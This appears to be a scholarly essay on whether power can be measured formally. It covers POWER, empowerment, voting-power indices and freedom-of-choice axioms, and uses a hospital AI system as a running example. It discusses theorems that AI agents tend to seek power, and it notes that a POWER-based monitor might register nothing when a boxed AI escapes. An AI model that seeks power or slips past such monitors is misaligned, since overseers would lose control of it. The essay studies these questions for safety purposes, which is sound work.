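A person's wants can change while their options stay the same. If an assistant talked Ana into wanting nothing beyond the kitchen, she could still open every door, so a measure of where she could go would not change. But many people would say that the assistant had gained power over her. Byrnes's argument is compatible with an exact definition of what Ana can do, but it suggests that any such definition leaves out part of what people ordinarily mean by empowerment, and that this part may be impossible to define exactly.

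Wentworth replied with an argument about corrigibility. A general intelligence probably solves problems by passing subproblems to further instances of its own problem-solving process. If those instances could overwrite one another's goals, the system would never finish anything complicated. Capable minds must therefore have some way to keep their parts from manipulating one another, and he guessed that there is a natural one. He admitted it was frustrating that the argument doesn't say what it is. Byrnes answered that human minds don't have such literally separate parts. Even if Wentworth is right, a True Name for corrigibility would not guarantee one for power.

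### The argument against a single measure

Lukes's claim that people must judge which effects matter before they can compare anyone's overall power has a counterpart for formulas:

1. Any measure of power must fix whose power it measures, to do what, against whom and over what period.
2. Neither the facts nor the ordinary use of the word "power" fixes these things.
3. Fixing them therefore takes value judgments.
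4. Reasonable people differ about the values involved.
5. Therefore no measure of power is neutral.
6. Therefore the search for one correct measure is futile.

Whether the head nurse or the AI system ranks higher depends on the period and the opponent chosen in step 1, even when everyone agrees on the facts. The nurse may change 20 shifts a month, all on one day if she wants, and the system may change five a day. In one day she can change more shifts, by 20 to 5, but in 30 days the system can change more, by 150 to 20. If the medical director can cancel her changes, but the system's changes take effect before he sees them, then in a single day she can change no shifts against his wishes and the system can change five.

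The managers must also decide whether to attribute the 150 changes to the system or to whoever set its daily limit, and whether to count every change equally.

Oberman makes one of these choices openly by measuring what a person can guarantee whatever an adviser recommends. This assumes the worst about the adviser, which Oberman calls a normative commitment. It follows the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that people are unfree if they are subject to someone else's arbitrary will, even if that person never interferes with them. On this approach, Mr Ortiz's kindness adds nothing to Rosa's power to keep her home.

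The sections that follow test steps 2 to 5 against the formulas that researchers use. Step 1 is less damaging than it looks. Anyone who calculates mutual information must name the signals and say what else the eavesdropper can observe, and nobody concludes from this that information has no correct measure. A single formula for power could similarly have blanks for the person, the opponent and the period. Users who filled them in differently would be using the same formula to answer different questions. "To do what" is the hardest blank to handle this way, because people who agree on the question may still disagree about how to weight the outcomes.

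Step 6 follows from step 5 only with the further premise that a measure must be neutral and unique to be of any use, and in general that premise is false. Governments draw poverty lines in different places, and where to draw one is partly a question of values. Yet a government that keeps its line fixed for ten years, adjusting for inflation, can see whether more people are falling below it. Similarly, the managers' measure could warn them that the AI system's access is growing even if the nurses would have weighted its abilities differently.

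The premise is more plausible when people want a measure to settle a dispute between them. If the nurses and managers disagree about who has too much power in the hospital, a score based on the managers' weights can't settle it for both sides. Wentworth's standard doesn't solve this problem, because a True Name is a formula that keeps working *as intended*, and the nurses and managers may intend different things. Even if each group had a robust measure of what it cares about, the two measures could rank the head nurse and the AI system in opposite orders.

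## The choices inside the formal measures of power

The hospital's managers could take their formula from the AI safety literature, where POWER and empowerment each turn a position into a single number. To use either formula, somebody must first choose several settings, such as which goals to consider and how far ahead to look. Some of these settings are technical, some are political, and some are both. A setting is *technical* if evidence or the needs of the calculation can determine it, and *political* if people with different values or interests would choose differently and no evidence could show who was right.

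### POWER

Some researchers warn that capable AI systems would seek power, and others reply that this projects human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed POWER to clarify that argument, by proving what optimal agents would tend to do in a given environment. They took power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, and defined it as

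POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E_{R∼D} [ V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ].

Here s is the agent's current state and γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1. R is a reward function, which gives every state a number and represents one possible goal. D is the prior probability distribution over these goals. V*_R(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent with goal R could expect from s onwards. E_{R∼D} is the average over all goals, weighted by their probabilities.

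The rest of the formula makes two corrections. It subtracts R(s), the reward for the agent's current state, because the agent has no control over that reward. It also multiplies by (1 − γ)/γ, which converts a discounted total over all future steps into a value per step. For example, a reward of 0.6 at every step after the current one adds up to 0.6γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor gives 0.6 again.

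In their main illustration, Turner and colleagues drew the reward for each state at random between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent that has shut down can only stay in that state, so its POWER is the average of one draw, 0.5. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the one with the higher reward, and the higher of two draws averages 2/3. In general, the highest of k draws averages k/(k + 1).

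### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's empowerment, which dates from 2005, measures control without mentioning goals. In the form that Turner and colleagues quote from a later introduction to the subject, it is

𝔈_n(s) = max_{p(a)} I(A; S_n).

A is a sequence of n actions that the agent takes from state s, and S_n is the state it observes n steps later. I is mutual information, in bits. The agent picks each action sequence a with probability p(a), and the formula uses the probabilities that maximize the mutual information. Empowerment can be thought of as the most information the agent could send through its actions, with the later state as the message received. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps.

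A designer can use the formula without knowing what anybody wants, because it does not include goals. Turner and colleagues cite work in which a computer-controlled character that minimised a person's empowerment behaved as an adversary, while systems that maximised it were helpful.

### A worked example

Person One and Person Two are going out for the evening. Person One can walk to the library or the swimming pool, and she always arrives. Person Two takes a taxi and can ask for the library, the pool, the theatre or the concert hall. The driver takes him there 75% of the time and otherwise to one of the other three places at random, so each wrong place has a chance of 1/12. Both people stay wherever they end up, so the discount factor cancels out and POWER is the average reward of the place each person reaches.

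Suppose that each place's reward is a random draw between 0 and 1. Person One goes to the better of her two places, so her POWER is 2/3, or about 0.667. Person Two asks for his favourite of the four, which is worth 0.8 on average. The four rewards add up to 2 on average, so the other three places are worth (2 − 0.8)/3 = 0.4 each. His POWER is therefore

0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.70.

Person One's empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit, because her destination always shows which of two choices she made. If the driver never made mistakes, Person Two's would be log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The mistakes leave an observer who sees where he ended up unsure what he asked for, which costs

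0.75 × log₂(1/0.75) + 3 × (1/12) × log₂ 12 ≈ 0.31 + 0.90 = 1.21 bits.

That leaves him about 0.79 bits. Person Two has more POWER and Person One has more empowerment.

POWER and empowerment treat the driver's mistakes differently. POWER includes the value of a wrong destination, which averages 0.4 for Person Two, while empowerment includes only how much the destination depends on Person Two's choice. If the driver were right less than two-thirds of the time, Person One would score higher on both measures, and if the driver were right more than about 81% of the time, Person Two would. Between those rates, the ranking depends on the formula.

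Someone has reason to use POWER if they want to know how well Person Two's evenings are likely to go, and empowerment if they want to know whether his evenings follow his decisions. Watching the taxi more closely would not settle which measure to use.

### Which goals to average over

Now suppose that the theatre and the concert hall are worth nothing to anyone, while the library and the pool still have random rewards between 0 and 1. Person One's POWER is still 0.667. Person Two asks for the better of the library and the pool, which is worth 2/3 on average, while the worse one is worth 1/3. His POWER falls to

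0.75 × 2/3 + (1/12) × 1/3 + (2/12) × 0 ≈ 0.53.

Person One now has more POWER, though neither person has gained or lost an option. A smaller change would also be enough. If the rewards for the two shows ranged from 0 to 0.85 instead of from 0 to 1, Person Two's POWER would be about 0.65, which is below Person One's.

Treating all four places alike isn't enough to avoid the problem, as the last two rows of this table show.

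| Prior over goals | POWER of Person One | POWER of Person Two |
|---|---|---|
| Every place has a random reward between 0 and 1 | 0.667 | 0.70 |
| The same, but both shows are worth 0 | 0.667 | 0.53 |
| One place, equally likely to be any of the four, is worth 1 and the rest 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| One place, equally likely to be any of the four, is worth 0 and the rest 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

In the third row, each person wants to reach one particular place. Person One can reach it 50% of the time and Person Two 75%. In the last row, each person wants to avoid one particular place. Person One can always avoid it, but the taxi takes Person Two there one time in twelve. Neither prior favours any place, yet they rank the two people in opposite orders. Choosing between them means deciding whether power is more about getting what one wants or avoiding what one dreads.

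Averaging is also a choice. One could instead draw a set of tastes at random, as in the first row, and ask which position suits them better. Half the time the best of the four places is the library or the pool, and Person One's position is better because she is certain to get there. Hers is also better in some of the other cases, when her best place is nearly as good as his and she avoids the risk. Her position is better for about 59% of tastes, but his has more POWER because the difference is larger when his is better.

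Turner and colleagues found the same gap in a small environment of their own. One action led to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, but the second action was twice as likely to be optimal. They explain that POWER depends on the mean of the optimal values, whereas the probability that an action is optimal behaves more like a median.

Whether a prior is technical or political depends on what it represents. If it is a forecast of what a particular AI system wants, evidence about how developers trained the system can show that the forecast is wrong. If it sets how much each outcome adds to a person's power, as in a score for the head nurse, it is a view about what matters in her work, and a nurse and a manager who agree on every forecast could still disagree about it.

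### The dispute over priors

Turner and colleagues say that POWER depends on the prior over goals. If the prior is certain that the agent's only goal is to be shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. In the question session after a talk Turner published as TurnTrout, a listener identified as habryka objected that averaging over goals "is not a free operation", because somebody must decide how much weight each goal gets. If most of the weight goes to strange goals that favour being unable to do things, an agent will want to shut itself off. Turner replied that in a finite model one can use the distribution that assumes the least, which makes every reward equally likely in every state. He thought this recovered the normal notion of power without needing much information about which goals are reasonable.

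The theorems in Turner and colleagues' paper don't rely on that distribution. Suppose an agent can end up shut down, working in room A or working in room B, and its goal assigns the rewards 3, 2 and 1 to these states in some order. Shutting down is best in two of the six possible orders, and staying on is best in the other four. The theorems generalise this count to any prior over goals, even one that puts all its probability on a single goal. If the environment meets certain symmetry conditions, then among all the versions of the prior produced by swapping rewards between states, at least as many favour the position with more options as favour the other.

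In his 2024 paper, Thorstad objected to what he called designer neutrality. He argued that we want to know what will happen given the choices human designers will make, but the theorem describes what might happen if nobody used any judgment. He thought the theorem shows at most that designers should use some judgment.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the count of rearranged values is weak evidence of how any actual agent will behave, because an agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives an agent who prefers robbery, but he could not easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime but hardly affects his chance of becoming a criminal. The same could be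 true of an AI system that can learn values from reasonably good, though imperfect, training.

Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this. They acknowledge in a footnote that some of the swapped versions may be more likely in practice than others, although the theorem counts them equally. They also accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they answer that it may still be hard to find one of the versions that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. The theorem doesn't prove this claim, which is about how difficult it is to build AI systems. Turner and colleagues say that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

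The philosopher Christian Tarsney defends part of the approach in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He asks what we can predict about an agent when we know nothing about its final goals, and argues that this ignorance justifies three assumptions: no outcome is more likely than another to have a given value, no set of goals is ruled out from the start, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He then looks for results that hold for every prior that meets these conditions, so nobody has to choose one.

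The drawback is that many comparisons have no answer. The last two priors in the table both treat the four places alike, and giving every other goal a small probability would make them meet Tarsney's conditions without changing either ranking. So none of the power relations he defines would rank Person One against Person Two. He concludes that ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires substantive information about its goals. But he thinks the tendency to seek power predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

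Oberman cites Thorstad and Tarsney as critics who think the theorems' results come from the prior. This describes Thorstad better than Tarsney, whose main complaint is that the theorems make specific assumptions about agents' goals and the decisions they face, such as that an agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards.

Oberman responds by doing without a prior, since the person in his model has only one set of preferences. He also objects to POWER because a measure of power should track steering, not luck. For example, the agent that has shut down can't affect anything, yet its POWER is 0.5 because the state it is stuck in has some value on average. Its empowerment is 0 bits, but empowerment fails another of Oberman's conditions, that subtracting one figure from another should give the person's loss.

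His alternative suits a system that advises one person whose preferences are known. It is harder to apply to the hospital's AI system, whose goals nobody knows for sure. Even with one person, somebody has to decide which preferences to use. Oberman uses those the person had before the adviser arrived, which would count against an adviser who had changed them for the better.

Thorstad's objections are strong against anyone who uses the theorem to predict what AI systems will do. They are weaker against POWER as a description of a position. A bank vault contains many goods that a thief could want, however likely a particular visitor is to be a thief, and a guard may reasonably consider thieves' goals when deciding how much access to allow. But the guard has then chosen those goals because they are dangerous, and can no longer claim to be neutral between goals.

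### How finely to divide outcomes

In the example with three end states, staying on was best for most arrangements of rewards because the agent stayed on in two of the states and shut down in only one. Thorstad's Dreamland Problem replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between these states but never leave the network. With five such states and the same two rooms, there are seven places to end up, and the best one is in Dreamland for five-sevenths of the possible arrangements of rewards. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would now go to Dreamland and stay there.

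Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the argument with two bad options. If they accept the conclusion, engineers can remove the threat by telling AI systems about Dreamland. If they say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states are much the same and value them alike, they can no longer predict what agents will do by counting states, since shutdown could equally be counted as one state or a thousand.

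A defender might reasonably answer that a model's states should correspond to differences an agent could plausibly care about. Deciding which differences those are requires a judgment that the model's structure doesn't supply.

The evening out shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Suppose that somebody counts the theatre and the concert hall as a single outcome, "a show", with one random reward. Person One's POWER doesn't change. To calculate Person Two's, it helps to describe the taxi in another way. A driver who takes him where he asked two-thirds of the time, and otherwise picks any of the four places at random, gives exactly the same chances as before, since 2/3 + 1/12 = 0.75. With three distinct outcomes, the best is worth 3/4 on average and a random destination is worth 1/2. His POWER is therefore

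2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.667,

which is exactly the same as Person One's. Merging two outcomes has removed his lead. His empowerment also falls, to about 0.61 bits.

This choice is partly technical, because a monitor can't tell apart outcomes that its sensors don't distinguish, and a model with too many states may be too slow to compute. It is also political, because people notice the differences that affect them. The hospital's records might list each shift only as "covered" or "not covered". A rota system that decides whether a nurse works days or nights would then appear to have no power over her, so long as somebody covers both shifts. The managers who designed the records may never have needed to know about this difference, even though it matters to her.

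### How far ahead to look

Suppose the taxi driver now always goes to the right place, but the journey takes one step longer than Person One's walk, and time spent in the taxi is worth nothing. Person Two's POWER is 0.8γ, so he is ahead of Person One at 0.72 when γ = 0.9 but behind her at 0.64 when γ = 0.8.

Empowerment requires a choice of the number of steps, n. After one step Person Two is in the taxi whatever he asked for, so his empowerment is 0 bits, compared with 1 bit for Person One. After two steps he could be in any of four places, so his empowerment is 2 bits. Turner and colleagues criticise the choice of n as arbitrary. They describe a state whose empowerment depends on whether n is even or odd, so it does not converge as n grows.

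Turner and colleagues also point out that empowerment depends only on the state reached after n steps. Suppose one traveller can choose where to have lunch and, separately, where to have dinner, while another's choice of where to have lunch determines where they have dinner. If both have the same number of possible places for lunch, and the same number for dinner, they have the same empowerment at each time, although the first traveller has more control over the day as a whole. Turner and colleagues accept that one could adjust empowerment by measuring the information that actions carry about the whole sequence of states.

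POWER takes account of the whole sequence, but it still requires a choice of horizon. The discount factor γ plays a similar role to n, since a lower γ gives less weight to distant steps. Turner and colleagues proved many of their results for every γ, so those theorems don't depend on the choice, but a monitor has to use a particular value.

Engineers may have technical reasons for preferring one time horizon, such as how far ahead their model is reliable, and people affected by the measure may have other reasons. Mr Ortiz must give Rosa two months' notice to evict her, so she can be sure of keeping her home for one month whatever he does, but not for three. The association of landlords might propose a monthly measure of tenants' power on the grounds that short forecasts are more accurate. They would be right about the forecasts, but the measure would leave out the effect of every eviction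 notice.

### What other people will do

The calculation so far has treated the driver's mistakes as random, but the driver could also choose the destination deliberately. A driver who always goes where Person Two asks gives him a POWER of 0.8. A hostile driver who knows his tastes and takes him to the place he likes least gives him only 0.2, the average of the lowest of four draws. Person One's figure of 0.667 lies between the two.

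Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extends the definition to situations like this. The work was a research project that Turner supervised. The model gives each player a *type*, which determines that player's goal and is a random draw from a distribution that everyone knows. It also assumes a *strategy profile* σ, a complete description of how every player will act. In the notation used here, player i's POWER is

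POWER_i(σ) = E_t [ max_a E( r_i | t, a, σ₋ᵢ ) ],

where t is player i's type, a is an action open to that player, r_i is the player's reward, and σ₋ᵢ is how everyone else acts. In words, it is the best reward the player could expect, averaged over the goals the player might have, if all the others keep to their strategies.

In a *constant-sum* game, the players' rewards always add up to the same total, so one player's gain is another's loss. Stavrianos proves that the players' POWER adds up to at least that total, and equals it only when each player is making the best reply to the others. Suppose a win in chess is worth 1 and a loss −1, so the rewards always add up to zero. If two beginners play badly enough, either could beat the other by switching to perfect play, so each has a POWER of 1 and the sum is 2. As they improve, each makes fewer mistakes for the other to exploit, and the sum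 falls towards zero.

Playing better lowers the opponent's POWER but doesn't raise the player's own, because the formula already assumes that the player makes the best reply. Suppose the hospital's managers used multi-agent POWER as an alarm. If the AI system became better at getting its way against the nurses, its own figure might not change, so the managers would have to watch the nurses' figures instead.

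Using the formula requires specifying how the other players will act. In the comments on Stavrianos's post, Turner explained that he had first considered a version in which the others oppose the player's goal as effectively as they can, whatever that goal is, but decided that it wasn't quite right. He came to treat the other players' strategies as part of the player's situation, like the current state in a single-agent model. A reader replied that this creates a difficult new problem, since something has to determine those strategies.

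On Turner's view, a helpful driver makes Person Two more powerful. On Oberman's worst-case view, a person has only the power that would remain if the other party turned hostile. Evidence can show how a driver has behaved and help to predict what he will do next, but it can't show whether his good behaviour should count as Person Two's power or good fortune. Dev and Karl might go on disputing this about Mr Ortiz.

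### What the person could discover

Both formulas assume that the person uses their position as well as possible. POWER averages the values that optimal agents would obtain. The victim in Turner's firing-squad case therefore has high POWER, since the right twitches could in theory make the soldiers helpless. Empowerment uses whichever probabilities of choosing each sequence of actions give the highest result, and it includes sequences that nobody would think of.

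Turner and colleagues give another example. Some policy leads you to pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say you have the power to win the lottery. They add Turner's remedy for the firing squad case to the formula by replacing the optimal policy with a function that takes a goal and returns the best policy the agent knows.

One example is an environment in which an agent first goes left or right. Going left gives access to two end states that are easy to find. Going right gives access to three, but two of these require one exact action out of 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. With random rewards between 0 and 1, going left is worth 2/3 on average. Going right is worth 3/4 to an optimal agent, but only 1/2 to one that hasn't found the hidden actions. The ranking reverses again, this time depending on what the agent has learned.

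This remedy is hard to apply to many trained systems because, as Daniel Filan pointed out during the discussion of Turner's talk, they don't take a goal as an input. A program that has learned to play a video game just plays it, so it is unclear what it would do if "given" another goal. Turner agreed that this would be a problem for anyone implementing the measure, but thought the idea was still useful for understanding what people mean by power.

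Rob Miles raised another puzzle, about an AI system confined to a "box". If it can think of a good plan for getting out, it already seems to have the power it would gain by escaping. Turner accepted that this is an issue for any measure based on optimal value. An agent with consistent beliefs doesn't expect its power to rise when it carries out its own plan. It sees a rise only when something surprises it, such as being let out of a box it thought it couldn't leave. A monitor that assumed optimal play might therefore show no change when the system escaped, though its reading would have been high all along if its model of the box included the way out.

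What a system can find is largely a technical question that developers can investigate by testing it, although a test can miss an ability that appears later. For people, the assumption about what they can find is also political. Suppose the law lets Rosa challenge an eviction by filing a form within five days, but hardly any tenant has heard of the form. An optimal agent in her position would file it on the first day, so the landlords' association could publish a correct calculation in which she has nearly as much power to keep her home as an owner has. The tenants' union would want the calculation to use what tenants actually know, which would give her a much lower figure and support telling tenants about the form.

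## Whether axioms can single out one measure

The landlords' association and the tenants' union are unlikely to agree on a formula if each judges it by Rosa's resulting figure. They might do better to agree on general conditions before anyone calculates a figure. People using this approach, called the *axiomatic method*, list requirements, or axioms, that any acceptable measure should meet, such as that someone who can never affect anything has no power. They then try to prove that exactly one formula meets them all. If they succeed, anyone who accepts the axioms must accept the formula or give up an axiom.

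Researchers have used the method longest on voting power, starting in the 1950s. Voting is a favourable case because a written rule fixes what each member can do. Most of this research also allows only two outcomes, so nobody has to decide how many there are or how to weight them.

### Two indices for one committee

Suppose the hospital sets up a committee to approve changes to the AI system's permissions. The medical director has two votes, and the head nurse and the pharmacist have one each. A proposal needs three votes, so it passes if the director and at least one of the others support it.

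Votes are a poor guide to power. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, give the example of the European Council of Ministers between 1958 and 1972. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two, and Luxembourg one. A proposal needed twelve votes to pass, and every other country had an even number, so Luxembourg's single vote could never change the result.

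Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed an index in 1954 that considers every order in which the committee members could declare their support, one at a time. In each order, the member whose votes bring the total to at least three is *pivotal*. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the fraction of orders in which that member is pivotal. If the director declares first, the next member is pivotal, which is the nurse in one order and the pharmacist in another. The director is pivotal in the other four of the six orders. The index is therefore 2/3 for the director and 1/6 for each of the others.

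The jurist John Banzhaf proposed a different index in 1965, which the scientist Lionel Penrose had largely anticipated in 1946. It leaves out the order of speaking and treats every combination of votes as equally likely. A member's power is the chance that their vote decides the result. The nurse and the pharmacist can vote in four ways between them, and the director's vote matters in all but the one where both are against, so the director's figure is 3/4. The nurse's vote matters only if the director is in favour and the pharmacist against, so her figure is 1/4, and the pharmacist's is the same. Dividing each figure by their sum, 5/4, gives the normalised Banzhaf index of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

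The director has four times as much power as the nurse by the Shapley–Shubik index and three times as much by Banzhaf's.

### One axiom apart

Each index has a proof of uniqueness. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, explains that the Shapley–Shubik index and the Banzhaf index, before normalising, are each the only index that meets a certain set of four conditions. Three of the conditions are the same in both sets:

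- *Anonymity.* Only a member's role under the voting rule affects the figure, not the member's name.
- *Null player.* A member whose vote never makes a difference, like Luxembourg, has no power.
- *Transfer.* Take any two voting rules and combine them into a strict rule, which passes a proposal only if both would pass it, and a lenient rule, which passes it if either would. A member's power under the two original rules must add up to the same total as under the strict and lenient rules.

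The Shapley–Shubik index follows from adding the condition that the members' figures always sum to 1. The Banzhaf index follows from requiring instead that they sum to the number of cases in which some member's vote is decisive, divided by the number of ways the other members can vote.

The committee's rule is the lenient combination of two pair rules, "the director and the nurse must agree" and "the director and the pharmacist must agree". Their strict combination is "all three must agree". The transfer condition fixes a member's power on the committee as the sum of their power under the two pair rules, minus their power under the rule that all three must agree.

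Under a pair rule, the person left out has no power, and the other two have 1/2 each on either index. The indices differ only when all three must agree. The three members are then in the same position, so their figures must be equal. The Shapley–Shubik index gives them 1/3 each to make the total 1. Banzhaf's gives them 1/4 each, since a member's vote matters only when both of the others are in favour. The director's power is therefore

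1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3 or 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4,

and the nurse's is 1/2 + 0 − 1/3 = 1/6 or 1/2 + 0 − 1/4 = 1/4.

The dispute over the formulas is now about whether a committee's power always adds up to the same total. Suppose a committee of three with one vote each switches from requiring unanimity to requiring a simple majority. Felsenthal and Machover point out that each member's share of the power is still 1/3, but the chance of casting a decisive vote rises from 1/4 to 1/2. Someone who thinks of power as a fixed total that members divide will say nothing has changed, while someone who thinks of it as the chance of making a difference will say everyone has gained. A proof that assumes one of these views won't persuade someone who holds the other.

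Napel admits that Banzhaf's summing condition is artificial. Adopting it comes close to assuming the answer, because it already contains a count of decisive votes. Laruelle and Valenciano (2001), in *Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf Indices Revisited*, replaced most of the old conditions with more transparent ones. Again, a single axiom separated the two indices, apart from the choice of scale.

### How the members vote

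Straffin (1977), in *Homogeneity, independence, and power indices*, traced the difference to assumptions about voters. Suppose each member votes yes with some probability. Under Straffin's *homogeneity* assumption, all members share one probability, drawn at random between 0 and 1. Under his *independence* assumption, each member's probability is drawn separately.

The director's vote matters unless the nurse and the pharmacist both vote no. If both vote yes with the same probability p, the director's vote matters with probability 1 − (1 − p)², which averages 2/3 over all values of p from 0 to 1. If each has a separate probability, each votes no half the time on average, and the director's vote matters with probability 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. The first assumption, homogeneity, gives the Shapley–Shubik index, and the second, independence, gives Banzhaf's.

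This seems to make the choice a technical one, since the managers could read the committee's minutes to see whether members tend to vote alike. Leech (1989) recommends roughly this approach in *Power Indices and Probabilistic Voting Assumptions*. He thinks the Shapley–Shubik index suits bodies whose members share a set of values, and Banzhaf's suits bodies whose members act independently. He also proved that Banzhaf's index needs weaker assumptions than Straffin had used. The members' probabilities of voting yes can be drawn independently from any distributions with a mean of 1/2. The Shapley–Shubik index requires that the members' common probability be equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

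But the minutes are relevant only if the managers want to know about these particular members. Felsenthal and Machover study *a priori* voting power, the part of a member's power that comes from the rule alone. They deliberately ignore skill, alliances and preferences, and compare equal voting power with equality before the law, which isn't meant to give people equal results. A hospital writing a rule for members it hasn't yet appointed wants this kind of figure, and it can't learn from the present members' votes which assumption to make.

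The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices always rank members in the same order if the rule counts votes against a quota, as the committee's does. Napel gives a rule for which the orders differ. In a hospital version of that rule, a proposal needs the support of at least two of four doctors and at least three votes on a second panel, where the chair has two votes and three nurses have one each. A doctor has more power than a nurse on Banzhaf's index (0.188 against 0.172) but less on the Shapley–Shubik index (0.093 against 0.105).

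### Influence and a share of the prize

Felsenthal and Machover think the two indices formalise different ideas of power. The first is power as influence, a member's ability to affect whether a proposal passes. The second is power as a prize, the share a member can expect of a fixed reward that the winning side divides among its members. Shapley and Shubik's index came from game theory, where it estimates what a player can expect to win in bargaining.

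If the committee were dividing a bonus among the members who had voted for the winning plan, it would be natural to think of power as a share of a prize. But a change to the AI system's permissions affects everyone in the hospital, including those who voted against it. The sociologist James Coleman made a similar objection in 1971, arguing that the usual question is whether a group will take some action, not how the winners will divide the gains. *Voting power measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2005) describes how researchers came to confuse influence with a share of a prize, and so treated influence as something members could transfer and add up like money.

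Measures of influence have converged to some extent, as definitions of computability did in logic. Banzhaf, Coleman and others reinvented parts of Penrose's measure without knowing of his work, and Felsenthal and Machover call Penrose's measure the only serious candidate for measuring this kind of power. But this agreement is less surprising than Church and Turing's, because the reinventors all began by asking how often a vote makes a difference, while Church and Turing had very different starting points.

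Power as a prize has fared worse, and Felsenthal and Machover suspect that it may have no consistent mathematical form. Shapley showed that his axioms permit only one answer. Felsenthal and Machover point out that this justifies the answer only if no equally reasonable axiom conflicts with his, and they believe they have found one that does. The same test applies to any uniqueness proof, and it is hard to pass because nobody can list every reasonable axiom in advance.

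Influence can be divided further, since Coleman distinguished the power to prevent action from the power to initiate it. The director's support is necessary for every proposal that passes, so his power to prevent is 1. A proposal can fail in five ways, and in three of them it would have passed if he had changed his vote, so his power to initiate is 0.6. Nurses who fear new permissions for the AI system will care more about his power to prevent, while a manager who wants to expand the system will care more about his power to initiate.

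Napel thinks most debates about which index is better are futile, and compares the indices to road maps and geological maps of the same area. That view is reasonable for a scholar, who can publish several figures, but the hospital still has to write one rule.

### Counting options

Economists have used the same method on freedom of choice, which is closer to the measures that AI safety researchers want. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom*, describes the usual approach. The economist ranks sets of options by whether one offers at least as much freedom as another, rather than scoring each set directly, then imposes axioms on this ranking and works out what rule it must follow.

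Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that three plausible axioms leave only one rule, which is to count the options. The axioms are:

1. All sets with just one option offer the same freedom, because none of them offers any choice.
2. Having two options offers more freedom than having only one of them.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

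The proof works as follows for Ben, who can reach the kitchen and the library, and Cleo, who can reach the garden and the workshop. Axiom 1 makes having only the kitchen equal to having only the garden. Axiom 3 lets us add the library to both, so kitchen and library is equal to garden and library. In the same way, having only the library is equal to having only the workshop, and adding the garden to both makes garden and library equal to garden and workshop. Ben and Cleo therefore have equal freedom. The dominance order left them unranked, but the axioms imply that they are tied, without anyone deciding how much a library is worth compared with a workshop.

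Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting options a "naive principle". The economist Amartya Sen objected that freedom depends on the quality of the options as well as their number. On this view, someone who must choose among three jobs she considers dreadful is less free than someone who has three she would be glad to have. Carter, who measures the physical extent of the available actions, would reply that the second person has better options but not more freedom.

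Sen's objection is especially strong for the power of an AI system. Suppose one program can only cancel a surgeon's leave, and another can only switch to a different brand of printer paper. Neither has a choice, so axiom 1 makes their power equal. By axiom 3, it remains equal when we give each program the option to do nothing. The hospital's managers won't accept that these two programs have equal power, so they have to give up axiom 1 or axiom 3. They might reject axiom 3 because being able to refrain matters more when the alternative is serious. But then they need another rule for how much each added option matters, which brings back the weights that the axioms seemed to make unnecessary.

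Other economists have changed the axioms to get other rules. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, compared three classes of rankings and gave each its own set of axioms. One is Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule, and another is based on how wide a range the options cover. Under the range-based ranking, a choice between a car and a train can offer more freedom than a choice between two cars that differ only in colour.

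### The axioms for goal-attainment power

The most thorough use of the method for AI is *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which Heitzig and Potham published in August 2026. They define a person's power in two stages. The first gives each possible goal g a score C_g, which is the probability that the person will attain it, reduced by a discount factor for each step of delay. A goal is a set of states in which the person would have what they wanted. The second combines the scores into goal-attainment power,

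I = log₂ Σ_g (C_g)^ζ,

where ζ, the Greek letter zeta, is a *reliability parameter* greater than 1. A higher ζ counts uncertain goals for less. It makes no difference to goals that the person is certain to attain at once, since each of those scores 1.

The probabilities come from a model of how people with each goal would behave, so the measure doesn't count a firing squad's victim as able to survive through a miraculous series of twitches. The axioms don't supply this model, so the designer has to add it.

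The conditions on the scores do not single out one formula. They require, for example, that the score for an unattained goal depend only on the probabilities of the scores one step later, and that it rise when those scores rise. Heitzig and Potham prove that the score must then come from averaging the later scores in some way, but many ways qualify. They considered adding stricter conditions, but found some hard to defend and others too complicated to state. They therefore made what they call a "pragmatic choice" of the simplest form, an ordinary average multiplied by the discount factor.

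The seven conditions on combining the scores do more:

| Condition | What it fixes |
|---|---|
| *Neutrality*: only the list of scores matters, not which goal has which score | No goal counts for more than another |
| *Continuity and increase*: power rises smoothly with the score for any goal | Every possible goal contributes |
| *Independence*: goals that score the same in two positions don't affect which position ranks higher | Power depends on a sum, with one term for each goal |
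| *Unreachable goals*: adding a goal that the person can't attain changes nothing | A score of 0 adds 0 |
| *Reliability preference*: moving some score from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | High scores add more than in proportion |
| *Delay invariance*: discounting all scores equally doesn't change any ranking | Each term is the score raised to a power ζ above 1 |
| *Composition additivity*: a person's power in two unconnected situations adds up | The measure is the logarithm of the sum |

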